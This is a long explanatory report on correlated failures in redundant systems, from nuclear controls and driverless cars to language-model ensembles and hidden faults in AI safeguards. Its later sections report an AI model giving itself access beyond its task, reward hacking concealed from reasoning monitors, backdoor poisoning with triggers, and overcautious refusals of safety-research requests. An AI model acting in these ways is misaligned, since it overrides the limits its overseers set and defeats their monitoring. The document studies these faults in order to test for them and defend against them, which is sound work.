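On a mailing list for safety engineers, Martyn (2026) discussed a different project, in which AI had written five versions of a large program. Martyn recalled Knight and Leveson's explanation that people taught in similar ways make similar oversights, and wrote that language models might have the same weakness. Martyn added that nobody should call the technique adequate for safety applications without further research. The two 2026 studies show that the weakness exists, but neither isolates training as its cause.

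### Digital controls in nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) avoids relying on a probability that nobody can measure. Its 1993 policy, set out in the staff paper SECY-93-087 and the Commission's response, treats software faults as a credible source of common-cause failure in digital safety systems. Four identical channels may satisfy the rules on random failures, but the applicant must also consider what happens if one software fault disables all four.

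The policy has four parts. The applicant assesses the system's diversity and its layers of defence. For each event in the plant's safety analysis, such as a broken pipe, the applicant then assumes that a common-cause failure disables the digital system and calculates the consequences. Because the NRC considers an event and such a failure together unlikely, the applicant may use realistic assumptions instead of the usual pessimistic ones.

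If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needs another way to perform that function, or a different function that protects the plant as well. The applicant has to show that the same fault is unlikely to affect this backup. The backup can be equipment outside the safety-grade systems if its quality is sufficient, or manual action if operators have enough time. The control room must also have displays and manual controls for critical safety functions that don't depend on the digital system.

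In 2023 the Commission expanded the policy in response to another staff paper, SECY-22-0076. Applicants may now use risk estimates to decide how much protection a possible common-cause failure requires, and measures other than diversity may be enough where the risk is low. But a risk estimate depends on how likely the channels are to fail together, and the experiments show how uncertain that likelihood can be.

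In some cases, the NRC's reviewers can accept that a software fault needs no further analysis. The device may be simple enough for engineers to test every possible combination of inputs and internal states, or the system may have enough internal diversity. Separately written programs are only one way to provide that diversity. *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (1994), a report prepared for the NRC, lists six kinds: design, equipment, function, people, signals and software.

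Diversity of function and signals comes closest to what Littlewood and Miller recommended. One system might shut the reactor down when the coolant pressure is too high, and another when the neutron detectors show too much power. They have different inputs and specifications, so a difficult calculation in one may not be needed in the other. By contrast, three versions of the launch program all had to solve the same circle problem, however different their programmers were.

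## How often redundant AI models fail together

A trained model's mistakes are systematic faults, like programming errors, so every copy of the model makes them. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains this for aircraft engineers. After training, an image-recognition model is a fixed rule for turning inputs into outputs, so if it gets an image wrong once, it will get that image wrong every time. Running a second copy on another computer protects against a broken computer, but both copies will miss a sign that the model does not recognise.

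Showing one model several images of the same thing helps less than it seems to. Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. The model examines 12 images during the approach, and the system confirms the sign if the model finds it in at least six. Suppose the model misses the sign in 10% of images. If the misses were independent, the system would overlook about 50 signs in a million, well below its limit of 200. But successive images show almost the same scene. In the worst case, the model misses a particular sign in all 12 images or in none, and the system overlooks 100,000 in a million. Pai accepts that the images are not independent and uses the calculation only to set requirements. Engineers still have to test the system on real sequences of images.

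Language models usually generate text partly at random, so two copies can give different answers. This variation helps only if the right answer comes up often enough. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, put nine multiple-choice questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o 1,200 times each, without the passages the questions were about. On three of them, the model gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. A vote among copies could not correct errors that consistent, although the missing passages make the test artificial.

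### What different models share

*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) recommends combining models that have different designs, training data or random starting points. Such models can still have a lot in common.

| What the models share | How one cause can reach all of them |
|---|---|
| Training data | Every model that learns from a widely copied error, or from data that someone has poisoned, can pick up the fault |
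| Training methods | Similar designs and training goals leave models weak on similar inputs |
| Base model | Products adapted from one underlying model inherit its mistakes |
| Prompt | One misleading instruction goes to every model |
| Upstream inputs | A dirty lens or a corrupted search index gives every model the same false information |
| Provider | One company's outage or faulty update affects all its models at once |

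Shared inputs are easy to overlook as a cause of joint failure because they lie outside the models. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) describes models from different companies that all rely on one search index or one monitoring tool. If that source is wrong, each model can reason correctly and still reach the same false conclusion. Adding a second source of evidence might help, but adding another company's model that relies on the same source would not.

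### Cameras, radar and LiDAR

Self-driving cars combine cameras, radar and LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that bright sunlight can blind a camera while the radar keeps measuring range. But each sensor replaces only part of what another provides. Radar, for example, cannot read the colour of a traffic light. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) therefore recommends judging redundancy by the capabilities and failure conditions it covers rather than by the number of sensors.

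The traffic situation can be a common cause of sensor failures. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of a stationary object, which may be harder for several kinds of sensor to detect than a moving one. Even if sensors fail independently within each situation, they will miss more objects together than the product of their overall miss rates would suggest, as with the hard inputs in Eckhardt and Lee's model of software failures. The framework therefore estimates each sensor's performance separately for each situation. Dependence within a situation, such as dirt on both sensors, still has to be measured separately.

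Redundant systems would need far less testing if their subsystems failed independently. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails on fewer than 1 image in a million, engineers need about 3 million independent test images without a failure. If two subsystems failed independently, roughly 3,000 images for each would be enough, because two rates of 1 in 1,000 multiply to 1 in a million. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, found that neural networks performing the same vision task made correlated errors. Giving the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation, but not enough to reduce testing as much as independence would. Digits are much simpler than streets, so the experiment does not provide a figure for cars, but it is a reason not to assume independence.

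*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes a direct measure of shared errors. The score is 1 minus the proportion of inferences in each image that every detector got wrong, averaged over all images. A score of 1 means that at least one detector was right on every inference. The measure is suitable for comparing groups of detectors, but a safety engineer should also look at the individual misses. If every detector overlooks one pedestrian, the score drops less in a crowded scene than in an otherwise empty one, though the danger may be the same.

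The labels in the test set can be wrong too. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reviewed samples from four widely used image datasets and found objects that the annotators had not marked. The test counts a shared false alarm if several detectors correctly find such an object, and no error if they all miss it. Unmarked objects can therefore make the overlap between detectors' errors look larger or smaller than it is.

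Software faults can also make different sensors fail together. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* lists frozen frames and delays that corrupt sensor data before the car combines it. According to the paper, bad weather acting on a worn or displaced sensor can also produce errors that look like ordinary clutter and that a detector designed for single faults may miss.

Deliberate attacks are a harder problem, because an attacker does not choose inputs at random. Inputs designed to fool one model often fool others trained for the same task, so attackers can develop them on a model of their own. Using different kinds of sensor makes attacks more difficult but not impossible. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites a 2021 security paper on physical attacks that hide objects from cameras and LiDAR together. Even if two detectors miss the same object in only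 one ordinary image in a million, an attacker needs to find only one such input and can then reuse it.

### A simpler channel with a proof

Engineers have to measure the failures of a second neural network, but they can sometimes prove how a simpler channel will behave. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that drives with a neural network and has a separate safety layer based on LiDAR. The safety layer groups laser measurements by their geometry to detect whether something is there, without identifying it. Under stated conditions, it is certain to detect any obstacle at distance *x* whose height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the settings. Engineers can then calculate the highest speed at which the car is sure to stop in time.

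If the network misses an obstacle, the safety layer brakes. It can do this without a majority, so the network cannot outvote it the way two frozen sensors outvoted the correct one on the Lufthansa A321.

The drawback is that the safety layer brakes needlessly, because it cannot determine which lane an obstacle is in. Bansal and colleagues therefore let it use the network's lane detection. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane and ignores the rest. They let the safety layer use only network outputs that do not feed into the network's obstacle detection. If it used data from an earlier stage of the network's processing, one fault there could disable both layers.

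When the network gets both the lane and the obstacle wrong, a safety layer that uses the lane information protects the car less than one that ignores it. Suppose a lane fault endangers the car 10% of the time, an uncorrected missed obstacle does so 50% of the time, and a lane fault misleads the safety layer that uses lanes 50% of the time. With both faults present, the chance of danger is 55% without a safety layer, 10% with one that ignores lanes and 32.5% with one that uses them.

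How often both faults occur depends on what the two functions share. Bansal and colleagues call the functions independent if neither feeds the other, but both could still use the same camera, and a blinded camera could disable both. The guarantee does not cover faulty lane detection or broken sensors. It also assumes that obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it is strong for a parked car in the road but does not cover a child running out from behind it.

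### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

Cars in a fleet can share a backup as well as a design. Waymo's driverless taxis can request confirmation from a human in uncertain situations, which works well as long as only a few send requests at once.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic signals across nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests, and the backlog left some cars waiting and adding to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service and told the cars to pull over.

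The Voice of San Francisco reports that a Waymo director told a city hearing the cars had handled the early part of the blackout without much difficulty, but the requests mounted as it continued into the evening. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. One car could account for several of these.

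A small excess of requests is enough to cause long delays. Suppose, for illustration, that the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. Hardly anyone waits if 15 arrive each minute, but if 30 arrive, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting and the last one faces a half-hour delay. Waymo writes that its approach had worked during smaller outages, which is to be expected as long as requests stayed within the staff's capacity.

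The overload also weakened a second protection, the hotline that emergency crews use. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that, by Waymo's account, the surge delayed answers on this line. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that dispatchers called it 31 times and that in one case emergency staff waited 53 minutes on hold.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's account supports that view, since the cars requested help as designed. But every car followed the same cautious policy, so the design helped to turn one power cut into many simultaneous requests. According to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the taxis were also blocking each other. Clearing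 them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

Waymo responded with a fleet-wide update that gives the cars information about regional outages so that they can proceed more decisively. This should reduce the load on the staff, but the cars will rely less on a check that Waymo introduced as a precaution. An error in the update would also reach the whole fleet.

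### Language models that make the same mistake

Researchers have much more data on joint failures of language models, because hundreds of models have answered the same public tests. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on the multiple-choice questions both got wrong.

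| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The 60% applies only to questions that both models get wrong. It does not measure how common those questions are, or what share of all their errors the models have in common. A system that compares the two models' answers would raise no alarm on 60% of those questions. Random choice is also a low standard for comparison. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even models with nothing in common would probably agree more often than they would by chance.

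On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the rate was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and about 8 points higher for those with the same base architecture. On Helm, sharing a company added only 2 points. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when their companies and architectures differed. Links between models can also be hidden. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

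Buying a second model from a different company does not guarantee different mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that errors were less correlated on average between model families than within them, but the two ranges overlapped substantially among models of similar size. It also tested whether a detector could identify false claims that two models agreed on. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.83 on film reviews but no more than 0.68 on three other sets of questions.

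Shared mistakes also make a model worse at checking another model's work. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it overrated those less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The effect was often larger for models from the same company. The grading model also underrated more accurate models because it rejected correct answers to questions it had gotten wrong.

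*The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) proposes measuring how much of the vote can go to the same wrong answer, rather than counting companies, prompts or tools, because a wrong answer can win a majority only when models make the same mistake.

### When every model is wrong

The three-channel example showed that pairwise figures cannot determine how often a whole group fails. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured the group failure rate directly for 67 models from 21 providers. On 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500, all 67 models were wrong, an all-fail rate of 5.2%.

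Chen then used the pairwise figures to predict how often all 67 models would fail on the same question. In the calculation, each model has a hidden score on every question and errs when the score falls below a threshold. Chen set the correlations between scores to match, as closely as possible, how often each pair erred together. The predicted rate was 2.3% of questions, less than half the observed rate. In a simpler version of the calculation, the prediction matched the observed rate for groups of two but fell further below it as Chen added models.

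A few questions that every model gets wrong would produce this pattern. Suppose 5% of questions are of this kind, and each model errs independently on 20% of the rest. Two models are then both wrong on 8.8% of questions, three are all wrong on 5.8%, and five are all wrong on 5.03%. Adding more models cannot bring the rate below 5%. The beta-factor model has the same kind of lower limit.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the estimate rests on 17 questions. The 95% confidence interval for the all-fail rate runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. The prediction also depends on the method. An earlier version of Chen's analysis used an unsuitable measure of correlation and found the actual rate to be 32 times the predicted one.

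### Why no vote or router can beat the ceiling

A majority vote and a router, which chooses a model for each question, both return one of the models' answers. If every model is wrong, the system is wrong too, so its accuracy cannot exceed 1 minus the all-fail rate. In Chen's mathematics test, that limit is 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%, so a perfect router could add at most 11.2 percentage points.

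The ceiling does not apply to a system that writes a new answer after reading the others, or to one that can decline to answer. Declining may be more useful for safety when the models disagree.

Actual methods stay well below the ceiling. On a mixture of easier tests with 15 models, a trained router scored 90.6%, while the best single model scored 90.1%. Three more sophisticated routers did no better. Chen also tried all 455 possible groups of three models. On average, a majority vote was 2 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member on the easier tests and 10 points less accurate on a harder one, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one.

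Mixing models worked better when their accuracy was similar. Three different models beat three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 points on one benchmark. The different models' errors had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for repeated answers from one model. On mathematics the gain was 2.0 points, which could have been due to chance.

### How the answer format changes the result

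Whether models all fail together depends partly on the question format. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, there was no question among 130 that all 52 models got wrong. Chen then removed the options and asked 18 models to write their own answers. All 18 were wrong on 10 of 79 questions, or 12.7%. The multiple-choice versions of those 79 questions had produced no joint failures.

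Guessing accounts for much of the difference. With four options, 18 models guessing independently would all be wrong only about 0.6% of the time. At least one nearly always picks the right answer, but this doesn't help a system that can't tell which answer is right. A low all-fail rate on a multiple-choice test is therefore poor evidence that a group of models would cope with open questions.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. A panel of five language models graded the written answers by majority vote. The all-fail rate rose to 24.1% when Chen counted an answer as correct only if all five approved it, and fell to 3.8% when one approval was enough. The judges may also share mistakes with the models they graded.

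### Could the answer key be wrong?

A wrong answer key can create joint failures where none exist. If every model gives the right answer and the key is wrong, the test records that all of them failed. Chen's prediction of 2.3% corresponds to seven or eight questions out of 330, so the excess is only about nine questions. If nine of the 17 had faulty keys or grading, most of the excess could disappear. (Removing them would also lower the prediction, so the two figures might not match exactly.)

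*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found wrong labels in fifteen benchmarks, some of them mathematical. In one problem, Jake brings 6 balloons to a park and buys 3 more there. The answer key gives 9 as the number he brought, but the correct answer is 6. Wrong labels are probably more common among the questions that good models miss. According to *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), 42–48% of the errors by the five most accurate vision models were on images that reviewers or automated judges had flagged as mislabelled.

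Bradley found the same problem in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with more than 12,000 questions. All 37 models in that analysis were wrong on 160 of them. On seven of those 160, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer, and in six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Bradley considers these cases exceptional. Agreement among the models across the 160 questions ranged from about chance level to unanimity, so faulty keys probably do not explain most of the shared failures.

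Faulty answer keys might also explain part of Kim and colleagues' finding that accurate models agree more on their errors. As models improve, they make fewer real mistakes, so questions with a wrong key make up a larger share of their recorded errors. Good models agree on those questions because they give the correct answer, which is then scored as an error.

Chen reports no audit of the mathematics answer keys. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) shows how one could be done, with reviewers assigning each apparent error to the model, the grader or the benchmark. Grader errors arise mainly when automatic marking software rejects a correct answer in an unfamiliar form. Chen's mathematics test also used automatic marking, and an earlier version of the software had lowered one model's measured accuracy by 26 percentage points. A mathematician could check all 17 questions by hand.

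The all-fail rate also depends on which models are in the pool, and Chen left out versions designed for extended reasoning. Adding any one model that answered more than 94.8% of the 330 questions correctly would bring the rate below 5.2%, and reasoning models had passed that score on MATH-500 by early 2025. The 5.2% therefore describes Chen's pool, not what the best AI systems can solve.

### Three models and a vote that can fail

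*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies safety engineering methods to a vote among language models. The system looks up a chemical and returns the hazard statements that the European Chemicals Agency lists for it. Three models read the same saved image of the agency's page, and the system keeps each statement that a majority reports. An answer counts as correct only if the full set of statements matches the agency's record.

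If *v* is the probability that the voting step itself fails, and *J* the probability that at least two models fail, then:

P(system fails) = *v* + (1 − *v*)*J*

Adding models can reduce *J*, but it cannot bring the total below *v*. The formula slightly overestimates the total, because the vote does not fail when two models omit different statements.

Tunctürk and colleagues ran nine chemicals through each model ten times. GPT-5-mini made no errors. Gemini-2.5-Flash failed on 7 of 87 usable runs, and the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed on 30 of 90. All the errors occurred on the seven chemicals with more than one hazard statement. On those chemicals, the two weaker models failed in 10.1% and 42.9% of runs, so both would fail in 4.3% of runs if their failures were independent. Tunctürk and colleagues assumed that such chemicals make up 80% of requests and that the voting step fails once in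 1,000. This gives an overall failure probability of about 3.6%, the lower end of the range they calculated for the vote.

| Arrangement | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0.05–3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash alone | 8.2–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 33.9–37.7% |
| Vote, calculated from the three models | 3.6–6.2% |
| Vote, estimated from its actual results | 1.2–5.0% |
| Vote, calculated with a voting step that fails 5% of the time | 8.3–10.8% |

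The vote was much better than either weaker model but not clearly better than GPT-5-mini alone. If the voting step failed 5% of the time, the vote would also lose most of its advantage over Gemini.

The calculation also includes a common-cause fraction, the share of the strongest model's failures that come from a cause affecting all three models. Raising it from 0 to 100% increases the upper estimate of the vote's failure rate only from 6.2% to 7.2%, because the strongest model hardly ever failed. The danger to this vote is a cause that affects only the two weaker models, which the fraction leaves out. The vote would have failed on about 8% of requests if every Gemini failure had coincided with a Qwen failure, and almost never if none had. The beta-factor model also leaves out causes that make only two of three components fail.

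In the experiment, the two models never failed on the same run, although about three such runs would be expected if their failures were independent. This is weak evidence that their errors differ, because the experiment used only seven chemicals. All of Gemini's failures were on one chemical and Qwen's were on three others. If Gemini's chemical had been picked at random from the seven, it would have had a 4 in 7 chance of not being one of Qwen's three.

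The vote returned one wrong answer in 90 attempts. A server error had removed Gemini's answer, so the other two models had to agree, and one of them omitted a statement. The calculation did not include this fallback to two-out-of-two (2oo2) voting.

The sample is too small to show whether the vote or the best model did better. Ten runs on one chemical are not ten independent tests, so the effective number of independent tests is between 9 and 267. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted chemicals instead of runs, the range for GPT-5-mini widened to 0.4–33.5% and the calculated range for the vote to 4.8–40.7%. The models may also have reproduced some of the classifications from their training data instead of extracting them from the page.

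Sending disagreements to a person would avoid relying on the vote, but weak models give the reviewer much more to check. In this experiment, at least one model was wrong on 37 of the 90 attempts. A reviewer would have had to examine all 37, although GPT-5-mini was right every time.

### What to measure before adding a model

The most useful measurement is a joint count on the same cases of how often each model is wrong, how often both are wrong, and how often their wrong answers match. Suppose the best model is wrong on 30 cases in 1,000 and a second model is wrong on 60. Suppose also that a reviewer sees every disagreement and always resolves it correctly.

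| Cases where both give the same wrong answer | Cases for the reviewer | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 20 | 50 | 20 |
| 2, about what independence predicts | 86 | 2 |

The second model has the same accuracy in every row, but it removes none of the errors in the first row and more than nine-tenths of them in the last. A buyer could not tell which row applies from the model's accuracy or its maker's name. When the two models disagree, a system without a reviewer or another safe response must choose one of the answers. If it always chooses the better model's answer, all 30 errors remain.

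A second model is most likely to help when it is about as accurate as the first, it uses different evidence, and the system can do something safe if the two disagree. A much weaker model can still be useful as an alarm if false alarms do little harm, but its output should not count as much as the stronger model's. When a simple check can prove part of the answer, such as running a program's tests or measuring whether the road ahead is clear, that check may be more useful than another model.

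Testers should draw cases from the conditions in which the system will work, and count difficult conditions separately, such as night driving or documents with several hazard statements. They should count each sign, scene or chemical only once, since repeated looks at the same one add little information. Showing with 95% confidence that two models fail together on fewer than 1 case in 1,000 takes about 3,000 separate cases without a joint failure. If joint failures occur, testers should check the answer key for each one before attributing it to the models.

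## Hidden faults in AI systems and how to test for them

Counts of joint failures include only the errors that testers see. An AI system can also have latent faults, which nobody has detected. These faults can be in the model, in a safeguard such as a filter or monitor, or in the training process.

| Where the fault is | What people see in the meantime | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Normal behaviour, until an input triggers the fault | More varied tests, and close attention to real use |
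| Safeguard | No alarms, as if nothing were wrong | A known bad case sent through the live system |
| Training process | A model that trains normally and scores well | Inspection of what the training software receives |

### Behaviour that only some inputs trigger

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses the risks of Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company released to a small group of customers in April 2026. It describes a learned fault that appears only with certain inputs. Claude had been refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research. Engineers traced the refusals to an imbalance in the training data, which had made the model refuse prompts written in a certain style. A test without such prompts would have missed the fault.

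Mythos Preview also had a more serious fault. It sometimes got around obstacles recklessly, for example by giving itself more access to a computer system than its task allowed. The worst cases did not appear in Anthropic's tests and came to light only after staff had started using the model for complicated work. The company admits that it did not know how risky the model was when it first allowed that use. Monitoring during training had shown loosely similar behaviour, but staff could not tell whether it would carry over to real tasks.

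### A filter that was off for eleven months

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors test and rate its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the gap, using a risk report the company published in August. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

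A single setting, meant only for internal use, had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Without the logging, flagged exchanges never reached a reviewer, and there was no record that could have shown the blocking was off. The Next Web does not report how Anthropic discovered this.

The raw transcripts still existed, so Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the users had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clear misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk.

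That is reassuring about the 62, but less so about the red-teaming. According to the company, somebody seeking help with a weapon could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors, and their questions would have looked like part of the work. Finding no bad transcripts in a random sample of 30 is compatible with there being as many as 34 among the 378, at 95% confidence. Anything that Sonnet 5 failed to flag could also remain hidden.

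A simple check for missing alarms could also have shortened the gap. The search flagged about 25 transcripts for each week that the filters were off. Even if red-teaming happened in bursts, a working filter of similar sensitivity would rarely have gone several weeks without flagging anything. A long silence should therefore have been suspicious, but staff who watched only for alarms could not have noticed it.

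In February 2026, while the filters were still off, Anthropic rated the risk from its models as very low. It has since raised that rating to low because the assessment had not considered the contractor platforms. The company also says the discovery makes it more likely that there are other unknown problems of this kind. Similarly, when one generator fails, nuclear analysts become more worried about the others.

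In April 2026, an outside tip revealed a second problem on these platforms. A few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without its blocking filters for biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. As with the undetected failures in the earlier calculations, nearly all of the exposure came before Anthropic knew, so a faster repair would have reduced it by almost nothing.

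### A training error in three models

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of trouble. Developers generally try not to let the scoring software see this reasoning, because a model that loses points for admitting to a shortcut may learn to stop admitting it.

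In about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes, a technical error let the scoring software see the model's reasoning. According to Anthropic, the same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It affected only tasks in three areas, which were operating a computer's graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, an Alignment Forum essay (CoT is "chain of thought", the model's written reasoning), points out that this was not the first such error. An earlier, separate error exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. The essay argues that inspecting 100 random samples of the scoring software's input would probably have caught the larger error.

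If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones include at least one faulty episode is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. The inspector would still have to know that the reasoning was not supposed to be there. A sample of 100 would find the smaller error less than 1% of the time. Even if that error affected as many as 0.01% of episodes, the inspector would need to sample about 30,000 for a 95% chance of finding it.

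The essay's other suggestion, which avoids most of this work, is to change the reasoning in a recorded episode, leave everything else as it was, and check whether the score changes. Like injecting a known signal into a sensor channel, this test gives a clear answer without anyone reading the episode, so a computer could run it on every type of task.

Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. One reader of the essay doubted that it had any effect, because the score for an office task should depend only on whether the model completed it. Another replied that a model acting as judge would naturally mark down an attempt that contained a stated plan to cheat. Anthropic's report gives the second reader some support, since the software that received the reasoning sometimes included such judges. But the essay suggests that these accidents are probably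 not the main reason Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's.

A fault in a training process can affect models beyond those it trains directly. Mythos Preview was trained partly on transcripts from earlier models, so it could have inherited their habits. Anthropic also uses Opus 4.6, one of the three affected models, to monitor Mythos Preview's work. The two models share a developer, much of their training process and at least one known error in it, though this does not mean the monitor is faulty. To guard against shared blind spots, researchers themselves spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and tests. They chose a substantial minority of these without using any model's scores, and they found few important misses.

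### How a penalty turned detected faults into undetected ones

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. Talk of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%. Anyone who relied on the reasoning to monitor the model would have seen a large improvement.

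The shortcuts had not become rarer. During training, features of the solutions associated with reward hacking increased by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to Google's full safety report, quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

The table shows what this would mean for every 100 shortcuts at the start, assuming shortcuts increased by the same 26% as those features.

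| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

A monitor that noticed every mention would have had a diagnostic coverage of 89% at the start and 64% at the end. The number of undetected shortcuts would have quadrupled. (The 61% drop is much larger than the drop from 89 to 80, presumably because it measures how often words related to hacking appeared, rather than how many shortcuts the model mentioned.)

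The number of alarms depends on how many faults there are and what fraction of them the monitor detects. A 61% fall in alarms could mean 61% fewer faults, or 26% more faults that are each 69% less likely to raise an alarm. Distinguishing between these cases requires a second measurement. Google's researchers had one because they could look for signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves.

They also had a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the scoring software, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The size of the effect and how well it applies to other models are less certain, because the faulty run was small and was not part of any production model. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

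A developer can use a detector to find faults or to train them away, but after training against it, the developer learns less when the detector finds nothing. Anthropic therefore keeps its main monitors out of training. When a monitor reveals a problem, staff build a small separate test that reproduces it, then try to fix the problem with training data that doesn't resemble the test or the material the monitor flagged. After incidents in 2026, however, the company added a classifier to its higher-risk training tasks. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, engineers modified the classifier so that it would not reward the model for evading detection.

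The number of faults a company discloses is also an unclear guide to how many it has. Most of the cases here come from Anthropic, which may have more faults than its competitors or may search harder and publish more. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) had expected mistakes at least as bad as those in the August report, but had not expected the company to reveal all of them.

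### Poisoned training data as a shared fault

Someone who plants documents in a model's training data can make the model behave in a chosen way whenever a particular trigger appears. Until the trigger appears, the fault is dormant and latent. If several developers collect the same documents from the public web, all their models can have the same fault.

More clean training data won't necessarily dilute the effect of poisoned documents. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of very different sizes produce gibberish in response to a trigger. The largest model had 13 billion parameters and had learned from more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Because this effect was fairly harmless, the experiment doesn't show that an attacker could make a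 leading commercial model do something dangerous.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to find such a fault. If the trigger appears in 1 prompt in 100 million, a test with a million random prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. In service, the attacker decides when to use the trigger, so its rarity in ordinary prompts offers no protection.

Redundancy may not protect against a hidden fault. The voting models all receive the same prompt, including whatever triggers it, and comparing their answers won't reveal the fault if they all respond alike. A model that monitors the others can have the same fault. Using models from different companies helps only if their training data differ in the part that causes the fault, which a buyer usually can't check.

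Anthropic has measures against poisoning but says that it cannot rule this out. It also considers a model deliberately poisoning its successors' training data to be one of the main dangers to assess. The fault would then pass from one generation to the next, so an older model used as a monitor would not be an independent check on the newer one.

### Proof tests for AI safeguards

The tools that engineers use for shutdown valves have fairly direct equivalents for AI safeguards.

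| Tool | Equivalent for an AI safeguard |
|---|---|
| Exposure time | Time since a test last showed that the safeguard worked on a particular route |
| Proof test | Known bad cases sent through the live system |
| Diagnostic coverage | Share of bad cases that the safeguard catches |

On the contractor platforms, the exposure time was all eleven months, because the filters had never worked there. A weekly test would have limited the exposure to about 2.8 million exchanges instead of 133 million, assuming steady traffic. The test prompt would have needed to go through a contractor's account, because a test of the filter by itself could have passed every week, like the test of the gas detector with blocked ports. A full test would also check that the log recorded the prompt and that a reviewer received it.

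Anthropic has tested part of its monitoring of internal use this way. One stage flags suspicious transcripts, and a second discards about 95% of those flags. Researchers then receive around 30 summaries a week. Staff inserted five transcripts from a red-teaming exercise into a day's traffic, and the second stage passed on four of them.

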